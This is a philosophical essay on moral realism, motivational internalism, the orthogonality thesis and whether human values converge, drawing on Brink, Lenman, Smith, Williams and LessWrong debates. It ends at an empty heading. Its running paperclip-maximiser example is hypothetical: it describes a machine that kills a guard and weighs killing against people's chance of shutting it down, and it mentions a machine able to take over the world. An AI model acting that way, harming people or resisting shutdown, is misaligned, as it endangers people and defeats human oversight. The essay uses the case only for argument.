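David Brink, an American philosopher, accepts moral realism and denies that moral judgments necessarily motivate. *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* cites him and Peter Railton as examples of naturalists who accept externalism. (Naturalists, in this context, think that moral facts are part of the natural world that science studies.)

Brink's main example is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an apparently rational and strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but remains "utterly indifferent". A philosophy blog post, *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005), imagines such a person saying, in effect, that X would be the right thing to do, but so what, since Y will do more for them. According to the post, the speaker's character would be shocking, but the statement would not be incoherent. If it is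 coherent, then motivation is not part of the concept of a moral judgment, and internalism is false.

Brink does not think it is an accident that most people care about morality. As the post quotes him, moral motivation may depend on "deep" and widely shared facts of human psychology such as sympathy, so it can be common and predictable without being necessary. On this view, the paperclip maximiser knows that killing is wrong but does not care, because its builders left out sympathy, or whatever else makes people care about one another. You might likewise know that 13 push-ups are a prime number of push-ups without caring whether the number is prime.

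Some evidence suggests that human amoralists exist. Roskies (2003) describes patients with brain damage who have normal moral beliefs and make normal moral judgments but are not inclined to act on them, and calls them walking counterexamples to one form of internalism. But a commenter on the 2005 post recommended the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who thinks the data on psychopaths support internalism. These human cases are difficult because we have to infer both beliefs and desires from people's answers and behaviour, and an internalist can question either inference. We stipulated what the maximiser wants, so only its beliefs are in doubt.

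### Does the machine mean what it says?

Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, defends a modest internalism against Brink. He claims only that moral judgments involve some desire that favours the act, not that they always lead to action. The desire can show itself in many ways. A man who swears but thinks swearing is wrong might still bring up his children not to swear, or vote for the No Swearing Party. Lenman suspects that many supposed amoralists are only selectively indifferent, and asks readers to check their examples for this. The maximiser is not selectively indifferent, since it would vote for a No Killing Party only if doing so helped it make paperclips.

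Lenman, following Hare, replies that a thoroughgoing amoralist uses moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call wrong. Such a report is a claim about society, like an atheist's claim that Catholics regard a certain act as a sin. The paperclip maximiser may be excellent at making these reports. Lenman allows that an amoralist might apply a society's moral code better than the people who accept it, just as an atheist might interpret Scripture better than believers do.

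Brink complained that this fails to take the amoralist seriously, since we can conceive of someone who uses moral words without inverted commas and still does not care. Lenman answered that whether we can conceive of this is what the two sides dispute. He is right that Brink's example cannot settle the matter alone. But it is hard to see what would settle it in Lenman's favour, except an example in which the externalist description makes no sense.

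Lenman imagines a planet, Amorality, where people are much better than we are at discovering moral facts but do not care about them. Staff in their university departments of morality record these facts much as astronomers record the stars, and nobody's behaviour changes. Lenman finds this story preposterous and thinks that it shouldn't be if externalism were true. He argues that an isolated amoralist seems possible only because the amoralist borrows the meaning that other people give to moral words. If *everyone* used "good" to mean "what the others consider good", the word would mean what the others consider to be what the others consider good, and so on without end.

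This is a good argument against a whole planet of people who use moral words only to report one another's opinions. It is much weaker against the paperclip maximiser, which lives among human beings and can borrow moral words from them. It also leaves open whether the inhabitants of Amorality might have picked out their subject in some other way, as a human mathematician could coherently study which heaps the Pebblesorters ought to build, even if it would be odd to do so.

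Lenman also replies with an analogy to food. Suppose aliens who do not eat happen to be studying a property that all and only delicious foods have. Their findings would delight our chefs, but Lenman denies that the aliens are investigating deliciousness, because they lack the concept and cannot know, as we do, that these foods are "yummy". Similarly, the maximiser would have discovered which acts are wrong without ever thinking of them *as* wrong.

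Perhaps so, but this helps internalism more than it helps (c). Internalism is a claim about what accompanies a moral judgment, so its defenders can protect it by denying that the machine makes any. Premise (c) is about which minds a moral truth would move. If the maximiser reasons competently and the wrongness of killing does not move it, (c) is false, whether or not the machine's opinion counts as a moral judgment. Lenman's reply may even create a counterexample to (b). If the machine reasons well about everything and still cannot form the belief that killing is wrong, then a competent reasoner has failed to believe a moral truth.

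Lenman can accept this, since he was not defending realism. But a realist who accepts (c) needs to show that the machine's reasoning is flawed.

### Is the machine irrational?

Smith tried to show this. In *The Refined Moral Problem* (2023), he restates the three clashing propositions from his book, with the one about motivation holding only "ceteris paribus", other things being equal. His 1994 solution spelled out the exception by saying that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Depressed and weak-willed people can therefore make moral judgments that do not move them, but only because something has gone wrong.

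On Smith's account, to judge that it would be right to visit your mother is, roughly, to believe that you would want yourself to visit her if you were fully rational. If you believe this but have no desire to go, your desires do not fit your own view of what clear thinking would lead you to want, which is a kind of incoherence. So a belief can produce a desire in a rational person without an earlier desire to be moral. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, identifies the idea that moral judgments are both objective and motivating for rational agents as essential to this solution.

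Smith's argument works well for Anna, who says she ought to visit her mother but stays at home. Whether it applies to the maximiser depends on what the machine believes a fully rational version of itself would want. If it believes that version would want to spare the guard, it is incoherent by its own standards, and Smith can fairly call it irrational. But if it has thought carefully and concluded that a fully rational version of itself would want only paperclips, it is perfectly coherent. Smith could reply that the maximiser does not really judge killing wrong, or that it is mistaken about what it would want if it were fully rational.

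The second reply requires that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires, whatever desires they started with. Smith accepted this because he wanted moral facts to be the same for everyone. In *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, Lenman argues that Smith has not shown that we must expect this agreement in order to have moral commitments. You can be committed to kindness without expecting a fully rational Dalek, one of the murderous aliens in *Doctor Who*, to share that commitment.

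Smith has since changed part of his answer. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he asks whether reason can criticise an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake, and argues that his 1994 account was wrong. He now looks for a better one in what it takes to be an agent. This approach resembles the 2013 objector's Kantian claim and meets the same difficulty. The machine makes plans, revises its beliefs and gets what it wants. A philosopher who calls it a defective agent has to find a standard of agency that it fails to meet and that was not designed to exclude murderers.

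### Reasons the machine does not have

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, doubted that anyone could justify a charge of irrationality like this. In *Internal and external reasons* he distinguished two readings of the statement that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, it is true only if the act would serve some motive the person has, while on the external reading it can be true whatever the person's motives are.

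Williams thought that people can feel like doing something without having a reason to do it. If a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, Williams says he has no reason to drink the petrol, although he thinks he does. People can also discover reasons by deliberating. They may find a way to combine two aims, or imagine an outcome vividly enough to stop wanting it. The motives they start from include loyalties, emotional reactions and projects as well as selfish desires.

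Williams's example of an external reason comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his present motives would lead him to enlist. The family might still say that he has a reason to join. Williams argued that such a reason could explain something Owen does only if he came to be motivated by it. So the family seem to mean that rational deliberation would give him the motive, whatever he wanted before. But by hypothesis he has no motive from which such deliberation could start. Williams concluded that calling Owen irrational is "bluff".

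In the internal sense, the maximiser may have a reason to spare the guard. If he knows where there is more wire, killing him would work against the machine's own aim, like drinking the petrol. But if his death would bring more paperclips, the machine has no reason to spare him, and no sympathy or loyalty for its imagination to work on. Williams would still let us criticise it. He thought it sensible to call someone cruel or selfish, and remarked that the trouble with a purely egoistic person "is not characteristically irrationality". The same seems true of the maximiser.

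Williams did not assume that "there is a reason for you to do it" means the same as "you ought to do it". A realist can therefore say that the machine ought not to kill, even if it has no reason not to. *A puzzle about the rational authority of morality* (Brink, 1992) sets out four claims that cannot all be true: moral requirements apply to us whatever we want; they give us reasons to act; reasons depend on what we want; and helping others has no necessary connection with anything we want. Someone who agrees with Williams about reasons, and thinks that the maximiser's aims are possible, has to deny either that morality applies to the machine or that morality always supplies reasons. Realists can deny that it always supplies reasons. Some will feel that morality loses something important if it gives a murderer no reason to stop, but its claims can still be true.

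The table shows what each side says about the machine.

| Position | Which claim about moral judgment goes | Verdict on the maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Ayer's non-cognitivism | that it is a belief | it makes no moral judgment |
| Plato's view, as Mackie describes it | that beliefs alone do not motivate | it does not really know the good |
| Brink's externalist realism | that it necessarily motivates | it judges correctly and does not care |
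| Smith's 1994 rationalism | that it necessarily motivates, which he limits to rational agents | it is irrational, or it makes no moral judgment |

On Yudkowsky's account, a machine can work out which acts are right and ignore the answer. He does not need to decide whether the machine's conclusion should be called a moral judgment.

### What philosophers believe

Moral realists who write online often point out that most philosophers agree with them. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, for example, treats this majority as evidence that moral realism is true. Its definition of realism does not mention motivation, so philosophers' views on motivation are also relevant.

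David Bourget and David Chalmers asked about both in the PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers. The figures are the percentages of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each view.

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56 | 62 |
| Moral anti-realism | 28 | 26 |
| Motivational internalism | 35 | 41 |
| Motivational externalism | 30 | 39 |

Realism has a clear majority, while philosophers split almost evenly on the question about motivation, with many choosing neither answer, especially in 2009. In 2020, 62% were realists and 41% were internalists. Even if every internalist was a realist, at least 21% of respondents, or about a third of the realists, did not choose internalism. The 2009 figures give a slightly larger share. Both estimates assume that much the same people answered both questions, which is roughly true.

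So at least a sizeable minority of realists do not hold internalism, the view that most naturally leads to (c). The proportion who reject (c) is probably larger, because internalism leads to (c) only in combination with (b). Many respondents would also count Smith's qualified version as internalism, although it allows that morality leaves some people unmoved. The survey did not ask about any of this, and it can't show which side is right. It does show that moral realism, as professional philosophers use the term, does not include the claim that accepting the moral truth would stop the machine.

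### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, a mind can occupy almost any point. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as the maximiser wants paperclips, whereas it wants wire only as a means of making them.

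The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely or what a highly intelligent mind would believe about ethics. Someone who accepts it can still hold that every competent reasoner would recognise moral truths, as in (b). But they cannot consistently accept both moral truth and (c), because the thesis allows for a brilliant reasoner whose goals give morality no weight.

Hallquist wondered in 2013 whether this was what really bothered some of his readers, and plausibly it was. His examples from mathematics and science could not have reassured them, because nobody expects a proof about triangles to change what a listener wants. They had hoped that cruelty was fundamentally a mistake that good enough thinking would correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave this hope as his reason for rejecting the thesis. He thought that anyone who really accepts a practical version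 of it cannot see education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better.

That does not follow if Brink is right about sympathy. Education can improve people who already care somewhat about others by showing them whom they are hurting. Whether it would improve a mind that has never cared about anyone is a separate question that teachers seldom need to answer.

Some moral realists attack the thesis directly. One of their arguments uses the British philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares in the ordinary way about pleasure and pain, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, knows that he will be the one in agony, and knows that Tuesday is only a label on a calendar. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational. The realists add that a vastly intelligent being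 would recognise such preferences as irrational and drop them, and that it would do the same with a desire to maximise paperclips.

Parfit's judgment only weakly supports their prediction. Being rational can mean reasoning well, by weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, or it can mean caring about what is worth caring about. Parfit's man is irrational only in the second sense, and the example depends on his reasoning well. If "intelligence" means skill at reasoning, the example shows that a flawless reasoner could have a ridiculous goal, which is what Bostrom claimed. If it also includes wanting the right things, no intelligent being would maximise paperclips, but only because we defined the word that way. A machine that was unintelligent in this sense could still design factories and outwit the guard.

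These realists have a better argument about belief. A machine clever enough to take over the world would have to master calculus and work out which things are possible. It could not learn such facts by looking at objects, so its general ability to reason must reach beyond what can be observed, and the realists see no reason for it to stop short of ethics. This is a fair challenge to anyone sure that the maximiser would never discover moral truths. But our maximiser already accepts them, and the realists still need to explain how that knowledge would change its goals. They usually suggest that people have done something similar by reflecting on their evolved instincts and rejecting some. However, people who do this generally appeal to other things they care about, such as fairness or the suffering of someone they had overlooked, which Williams would describe as deliberation from existing motives.

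Another suggestion is that the machine might one day feel pleasure and see that pleasure is better than paperclips. If it did, it would have acquired a new desire from an experience, and we would have no reason to think that a machine without that experience was reasoning badly. The machine that felt pleasure would also need a further argument to start caring about anyone else's pleasure.

Realists have a stronger case when they doubt that real machines will resemble the maximiser. Developers train AI systems rather than writing a final goal into them, so an example in which someone simply specifies the goal may be a poor guide to what training produces. But this objection concerns only how likely a maximiser is, and a single possible one is enough to refute (c).

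A commenter on Hallquist's post proposed that agents will need moral rules much like ours if they live together, can hurt or please one another, and have to share limited resources. Someone replied that this works only if each agent has about as much power as an ordinary citizen, because an agent that could copy itself or buy enough computers would not have to compromise. The guard's case has the same structure. The machine negotiates when people have a 20% chance of shutting it down and kills when they have a 5% chance, though it knows in both cases that killing is wrong.

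### Which "ought" to act on

In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to a realist book by the British philosopher Timothy Williamson, Justin Clarke-Doane suggests that realists would have a problem even if no mind were ever indifferent to morality. He imagines a twin of our word "ought" that applies to different acts. Suppose we know that we ought to keep a promise and that we ought-twin to break it. We still have to decide whether to keep it or break it, and learning more about what we ought or ought-twin to do would not settle the question.

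The twin resembles the Pebblesorters' "p-should", but Clarke-Doane is asking what to do, not why one species cares about one standard and not the other. An externalist might reply that we can know what we ought to do without being motivated to do it. Clarke-Doane thinks this confuses motivation with deliberation, since a person could feel a strong pull towards keeping the promise and still wonder whether to keep it. He thinks only non-cognitivists escape the problem, because for them the question of what one ought to do is the same as the question of what to do.

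If he is right, any thoughtful person who asks what to do with a moral fact faces the gap between moral truth and action, even if no creature as strange as a paperclip maximiser exists. This counts against moral truth only if we assume that a moral truth must settle what to do. That assumption is another linking premise, this time connecting moral truth to decisions instead of motives. A realist can reject it and accept that someone who knows all the moral facts still has to decide what to do.

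## People who might still disagree after full reflection

Yudkowsky's theory does not require a paperclip maximiser to care about what is right, but lasting disagreement between people is harder for it to explain. He tied the meaning of "right" to the arguments that would change the speaker's mind, so each person who asks what is right is asking their own question. "Right" can still refer to the same thing for two people if their questions have the same answers. But if the answers would differ however long the two people thought, it is unclear what they are arguing about.

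The theory therefore needs some convergence, meaning agreement that people would reach if they were fully informed and reasoned well. The June claim allows for this, since the mind that rejects an argument need not be what *No Universally Compelling Arguments* calls a "neurologically intact human". But if humans would not converge, the claim about truth would be hard to defend whatever other minds might do, and readers would not need to supply a linking premise to reach that conclusion.

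### Shared machinery

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (June 2008), Yudkowsky gave a biological reason to expect people to be alike. Suppose that a complicated adaptation needs six genes, and that each occurs independently in 10% of the population. The chance of having all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million. Natural selection then does almost nothing for any of the six, because each is useful only alongside the other five and rarely occurs with them. If each gene occurred in 99% of people, about 94% would have all six.

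Complex adaptations therefore have to develop gene by gene, each new part spreading once the parts it depends on are nearly universal. Yudkowsky concluded that every member of a sexually reproducing species has the same complex machinery, apart from differences between the sexes and mutations that break something. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He thought the same was true of brains, and pointed out that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, fear, disgust and anger.

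This makes it unlikely that some people have an elaborate moral faculty that others lack, but it doesn't show that the same faculty gives everyone the same values. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a "something maximiser", which makes as many copies as it can of whatever object it is given. Two of these machines with identical designs will have different goals if one is given a paperclip and the other a pencil. If upbringing affects people in even a slightly similar way, people with the same moral faculty could disagree permanently.

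Genes can also keep people different. Natural selection preserves several variants of a trait when each does best while it is rare. The philosopher Tim Dean argues in *Evolution and Moral Diversity* that no single psychological type behaves adaptively in every social environment, so evolution kept a mixture of types. For example, suspicious people might do well where cheats are common, and trusting people where cheats are rare. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in *On Universality and Uniqueness* (1990) that evolution explains both a universal human nature and the genetic differences between individuals. So two people could have the same capacity for anger and sympathy but differ for life in how much weight they give each emotion.

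A commenter guessed that the post was laying the groundwork for a more or less objective human morality, and someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that it was not. In August, however, when readers asked why he expected people to agree, he appealed to psychological unity.

### Disagreement as error about a shared question

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that Yudkowsky's theory made moral disagreement impossible. If Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, they disagree. But as Chappell understood the theory, Bob means only that abortion violates Bob's norms, which Sally has no reason to deny.

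Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (August 2008) that Bob can be wrong about his own morality, just as a programmer can be wrong about what a short program will print. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can sense, or may never have heard a good argument about what makes something a person. His religious upbringing may still sway him, although he would reject its influence if he noticed it. Or he may have added rules to his morality only because he thinks right and wrong are whatever God commands.

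Sally and Bob, the characters in a dialogue by Yudkowsky, can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and could be mistaken about it. Each expects that most humans would come to agree with them after hearing the same facts and arguments, so they assume they are asking the same question until something proves otherwise. Bob adds that their moralities might differ in a way that nothing could resolve, as if one of them were a paperclip maximiser. In that case, both would be wrong to believe that they disagreed.

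Whether two people really disagree depends on a prediction about where reflection would lead them. Yudkowsky thought it extreme to say of another human that "we are only different optimization processes" with nothing to argue about. His caution is sensible as advice, because someone who gives up too early will miss any argument that would have worked, but it is not evidence that such an argument exists.

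The reader Roko thought evolution had given people shared feelings of disgust and approval only for situations their ancestors often met. He assumed that abortion was not one of them, and that people therefore have to compare it with something older. Some see it as helping a member of the tribe, while others see it as killing an infant. Yudkowsky asked why fully informed people with the same feelings would direct them at different things. One possible answer is that they had different experiences first, like the two machines given a paperclip and a pencil. When another reader asked how sure he was that ignorance and defects explain most moral disagreement, Yudkowsky said he did not claim to be sure at all.

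### Two people who differ about retribution

Suppose a man who committed a murder fifty years ago now lives alone and contented on a remote island. He will never hurt anyone again. Nobody else will ever learn what happens to him, so punishing him would not deter other murderers or comfort the victim's family. Ruth thinks it would be right to make him suffer in proportion to what he did. Daniel thinks it would be wrong, because it would only add pain to the world.

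Information can settle much of what people ordinarily dispute about punishment. Ruth might have overestimated how well prison deters crime, and Daniel might never have properly imagined the victim's last hour. Either might be repeating what their parents said. Suppose they correct all of this. They know the same facts, have considered every argument, and have got rid of every influence they would disown. Ruth still thinks the man should suffer, and Daniel still thinks he shouldn't.

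We might say that one of them is mistaken. Whether the man deserves to suffer would then not depend on what Ruth and Daniel conclude. Chappell's view allows this. He held that morality consists of standards common to all fully reasonable agents, and that Bob can be wrong about abortion even if only brain surgery would make him see it. Yudkowsky cannot easily say that Ruth is mistaken, because he explained moral error by the facts and arguments that would change a person's mind, and no remaining fact or argument would change Ruth's.

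Anyone who still calls Ruth mistaken needs a standard outside her own reflection. A commenter named Carl thought Chappell's standard was rigged because it included Chappell's own moral starting points. Carl argued that a superintelligent pencil maximiser could understand human ethics perfectly, and that only those starting points would make it count as unreasonable. Chappell answered that some facts about what is reasonable have no further explanation. He thought we already rely on such facts when we call a counter-inductive mind unreasonable even though it never contradicts itself.

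Ruth and Daniel might instead mean different things by "right", with only Ruth's meaning including giving people what they deserve. Both would then speak truly, and neither could make the punishment right or wrong by wishing. But "right" would no longer mean one thing for all human speakers, so Yudkowsky would have to withdraw his claim to mean the same by it as everyone else, at least about punishment. He anticipated a mild version of this in the imagined conversation, where Bob says that two people's meanings might be similar "up to the third decimal place" and so give the same answer about the case in hand. Ruth and Daniel could likewise go on arguing about slavery as a shared question. But the more cases they had to exclude, the harder it would be to distinguish this view from relativism.

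Or there may be no fact about whether the man should suffer. This follows naturally if "right" stands for whatever all human beings would agree on after reflection. The question about the island would then have no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a man of borderline height is tall. One such gap would barely weaken the claim that moral judgments are true or false. But if people would agree on nothing after reflection, "right" would refer to nothing, and no act would be right.

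### Muehlhauser's complaint

In Hallquist's 2013 thread, *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, agreed that Yudkowsky had shown how something like moral realism could be true in a purely physical universe. But Yudkowsky also seemed to say that it *is* true, and Muehlhauser could not find his argument for that. One possible argument is that people's values would strongly converge if they had better information and time to work out their contradictions, but Muehlhauser thought that Yudkowsky had not really argued for this.

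Hallquist replied that Yudkowsky expected convergence only from psychologically normal humans, and cited the posts on psychological unity and moral error. Muehlhauser called psychological unity an argument of sorts, but "more like a hand-wave". He pointed to nine works he considered pessimistic about convergence and said he knew of only one optimistic one, Michael Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem*.

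The complaint seems right, because neither *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* nor *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* shows that people would eventually agree. The first gives a reason to expect people to have similar brains, and the second explains what people are disagreeing about if they would eventually agree.

Smith had set himself a harder task, because he wanted agreement among all fully rational agents, human or not. On his account, being fully rational involves having true beliefs and making one's desires more coherent and unified, which can create new desires and remove old ones. Ruth, for example, might notice that she would not want to punish a young child, or a man whose brain tumour made him violent. If she looked for a principle that explained all her reactions, she might find that her wish to punish the man on the island did not fit it.

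Smith also pointed out that people once disagreed about slavery as stubbornly as they now disagree about other moral questions, and that moral argument helped to end that dispute. He thought the best explanation of such successes was that people who argue well are converging on moral truths. He admitted that they might not converge, in which case there would be no moral facts of the kind he had described.

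Slavery is only modest evidence for this. Wars and laws did much to end it, and many of its defenders held false beliefs about the people they enslaved. The example shows that argument can correct moral errors that depend on other errors, but Ruth and Daniel have already corrected those other errors. Brian Leiter, an American philosopher, draws the opposite lesson from history in *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010). Sceptics usually cite the customs of distant cultures or disputes about abortion, but Leiter develops an argument from Nietzsche about moral philosophers, who have reflected for centuries without settling their most basic disputes. These philosophers are not fully informed, but they have probably tried harder than most people to reason well about morality, so their continued disagreement counts against Smith's optimism.

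David Sobel questioned Smith's prediction in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999), one of the works on Muehlhauser's list. Matters of taste show the difficulty. Smith discussed one person who prefers wine and another who prefers beer. He counted their preferences as part of their circumstances, so both can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the wine bar. If we treat retribution in the same way, Ruth and Daniel can agree that anyone who wants it has a reason to exact it. But they still disagree about what should happen to the man, so this is not the agreement Smith was looking for. If we don't treat retribution as a matter of taste, we need some other reason to think that Ruth or Daniel would have a change of mind.

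Jesse Prinz's *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) offers an explanation of why people might still disagree after full reflection. Prinz thinks that moral judgments depend on emotional dispositions, which culture strongly shapes. In his view, people can reason from their basic values to new conclusions, but they did not get those values by reasoning. He cites evidence from anthropology and history, including societies that accepted cannibalism. An optimist who predicts that fully informed people would agree can reply that none of these people were fully informed. That is true, but it also means that the prediction has never been confirmed.

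Andy Egan, in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012), considered what a lack of convergence would mean for theories that resemble Yudkowsky's, in which something is valuable if we are disposed to respond to it in a certain way. If "we" means everybody and people's dispositions differ, nothing may be valuable. If each person's own dispositions count, the theory becomes relativist. Egan preferred a form of relativism and argued that it is less objectionable than it sounds. His argument does not show that people would diverge.

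### Ideally coherent eccentrics

The American philosopher Sharon Street has made one of the best-known cases against the idea that coherent thinking leads everyone to the same values. In a 2009 paper, she discussed "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly. One is Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Another is Allan Gibbard's Caligula, who aims only to make other people suffer.

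Many philosophers think that this Caligula has a reason to stop, whether or not he could ever recognise it. Street disagrees, because she thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, and Caligula's values do not imply that he should stop. She suggests that such characters seem obviously mistaken to us because we do not imagine them thoroughly enough. We picture an ordinary man whose one monstrous wish conflicts with many of his other wishes. A perfectly coherent Caligula would be so different from us that we might do better to think of him as an alien.

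If Street is right, coherence does not guarantee agreement, and Smith's prediction about all rational agents fails. Yudkowsky never made that prediction, so his view is in trouble only if a human could be like Caligula. Street's remark about how alien Caligula would be is slightly reassuring, because it suggests that most cruel people have other values that reflection could draw on. Ruth is harder to dismiss, because she could be an ordinary person who thinks that murderers deserve to suffer.

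### Psychopaths and the pill

In Hallquist's thread, a commenter called Moss_Piglet estimated that about 1% of the population are psychopaths and suggested that they might not converge with everyone else. Yudkowsky could exclude them only by denying that they are "neurologically intact". Moss_Piglet thought that exclusion evasive, citing evidence that psychopathy is a stable evolutionary strategy and not a malfunction.

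In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that a psychopath would still share a moral frame of reference with other people if, when fully informed, the psychopath would choose a pill that cured the condition. He said he would take such a pill himself if he learned that his ability to care about others was damaged. A reader objected that he would want the pill only because he already cared about others. Yudkowsky answered that he had said "damaged", not "missing", and that he would want the repair because he valued humanity and did not want to be cut off from it.

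Someone then asked whether this also works in reverse. If a person who wants to be like the rest of humanity learned that he cared about others *more* than is normal, he would seem to have the same reason to take a pill that made him care less. Few kind people would want that pill, which suggests that people judge such pills mainly by the values they already have. If so, someone who had never cared about others might well refuse a pill that would make them care. Yudkowsky conceded that some psychopaths might not be persuadable.

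He could still set them aside as damaged, but he would need a test for damage that does not depend on their moral conclusions. Otherwise, intact humans would converge by definition, and we would learn nothing about Ruth and Daniel from the claim.

Ishaan, another commenter, thought the examples need not be limited to psychopaths, since some perfectly normal people have strong desires for revenge. Ishaan considered it an empirical question whether humans would converge, and complained that some works on Muehlhauser's list are about rational agents in general. The example of Caligula doesn't show how many actual people would still want retribution if they knew everything. Ishaan guessed that humans probably don't converge, although their values may cluster around a single peak.

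Nobody can directly test whether people would still disagree after full reflection, because nobody is fully informed. Researchers could study how people's views on punishment change as they learn more about crime or hear better arguments, and then extrapolate. But they would first have to decide which changes are improvements in someone's thinking and which are mere persuasion, and they cannot settle that by observation alone.

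### Guesses made in 2026

Recent debate about convergence has used the term "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He proposed it as a goal for a very powerful AI, so those who discuss it often ask how much they would trust a particular person's extrapolated wishes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described a tendency in discussions of AI risk to extend distrust of this kind to more and more agents, including humans.

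Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, resisted that tendency in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (April 2026). He argued that dictators do many of their worst deeds to stay in power, and wouldn't need to if they were secure. He guessed that the vast majority of people, including bad ones, would end up wanting a world full of flourishing beings. But he also wrote that humans might "radically diverge" as they reflected. His optimism doesn't require Ruth and Daniel to agree, because a world designed by either of them might be pleasant for nearly everyone.

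A commenter raised the case of a zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. The zealot may at first want this because God does, and would then stop wanting it on learning that there is no God. But the wish may have become part of the zealot's picture of a just world, so that it could survive the loss of that belief. Habryka thought such fanaticism unlikely in people who hold power. The zealot resembles Ruth, and shows how someone could keep valuing retribution for its own sake after correcting the mistake that led to it.

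*many individual cevs are probably quite bad* (May 2026), a reply on LessWrong, is much darker. It guesses that between 5% and 50% of people would still value the suffering of others for its own sake, even with godlike knowledge and nothing left to fear. One commenter thought that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and another put the share who would want suffering on a large scale at under 5%. None of the three had any data, and they were not all estimating the same thing. If "right" requires every human being to agree, any of these guesses, if correct, would rule that out, since even 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. Most of the guesses would still allow agreement by a large majority.

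The May post also describes a difficulty that arises within a single person. Suppose Hitler gained both perfect knowledge and the power to change his own mind. If he gained the knowledge first, he might learn that Jews had not caused the things he blamed on them, and give up his hatred. If he gained the power first, he might make his hatred permanent before learning anything, for fear that knowledge would change him. What he would want after full reflection seems to depend on which came first.

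Commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One said that Yudkowsky's proposal was to consider every possible path and act on what the paths have in common. That may be good advice for a machine, but it leaves open what Hitler's word "right" refers to if his paths have too little in common. Another denied that Hitler would have any reason to make his hatred of Jews permanent, since he hated them only because of what he thought they had done. If the order does matter, Yudkowsky's account may fail to give "right" a definite meaning even for one speaker.

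One reader asked the author whether the people he feared included those who value justice for its own sake, even when it involves some suffering. He answered that hurting people in proportion to the harm they had caused seemed "completely fair" and that punishing someone's descendants for a small lapse was monstrous, with a grey area in between. Ruth would welcome this answer, but Daniel would ask why it is fair to hurt a man on an island when it could do nobody any good.

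## The 2010 dispute over aliens who eat their children

If Ruth and Daniel would still differ about retribution after full reflection, Yudkowsky's theory seems to imply that they mean different things by "right". He was reluctant to say this about two humans but readily said it about an alien species. In his 2009 story *Three Worlds Collide*, human explorers meet the Babyeaters, an intelligent, cooperative species that eats most of its own young and thinks this is good. The young can suffer, and the humans are horrified. In 2010, LessWrong readers argued about whether Babyeaters and humans disagree about morality or are talking about different things, and whether Yudkowsky's answer made him a relativist.

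### Strong moral realism

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had complained that contributors to the site dismissed moral realism although most professional philosophers accept it or lean towards it. Roko replied in *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, posted in January 2010, that few of those philosophers believed anything as ambitious as what he called strong moral realism, a view that had once tempted him. It holds that all beings, or almost all, would agree on how the universe ought to be, and would therefore help to make it that way, if they had enough computing power and could learn science and form an accurate picture of the world.

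The definition combines a prediction about agreement, which resembles premise (b), with a prediction about action, which resembles premise (c).

Yudkowsky's June claim, with one small addition, refutes the "all" version. A being that would help could be given a grey man who reverses only its conclusions about how the universe ought to be. It could still compute and do science, so it would meet Roko's conditions, but it would disagree. A defender might answer that moral truths are part of the world, so this being's picture of the world is inaccurate. The prediction about helping would still fail, because a paperclip maximiser could know every moral truth and keep making paperclips.

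The "almost all" version is harder to refute, because the June claim guarantees only one dissenter per argument. But a builder could give each helpful being an unhelpful twin by reversing its final decisions. In any finite collection that includes both members of every pair, at most half of the beings help. This argument counts all possible beings equally. If "almost all" means almost all the beings evolution or engineers will actually produce, the twins are irrelevant, because hardly anybody would build them.

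On that reading, strong moral realism is a prediction about aliens. In his reply to Roko, Ord likewise called it an empirical claim in something like exobiology. He thought that smart beings might refuse to believe any given philosophical or mathematical claim, true or not. He expected Roko's prediction to be wrong, though he would not have been surprised by considerable agreement among very different beings.

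Roko answered that a philosophical claim is not worth much if intelligent agents across the universe would not largely agree on it. He also thought that the weaker realism of most philosophers makes the same predictions as anti-realism. On both views, aliens with a different standard would not have discovered ours, and would not adopt it after learning how we arrived at it. He thought calling our standard "true goodness" would only give it a "Grand Badge Of Authority".

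Roko is right about the predictions. But when he demands that moral truth make a difference to what aliens believe or do, he is relying on the linking premise again. Ord had already given the reason to reject it, which is that mathematics does not meet the demand either. Still, Roko's definition was not a complete straw man. When someone asked whether there were any strong moral realists, one commenter claimed to be one and said that most of the others just needed more convincing. Another thought that many theists would qualify.

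### A different subject

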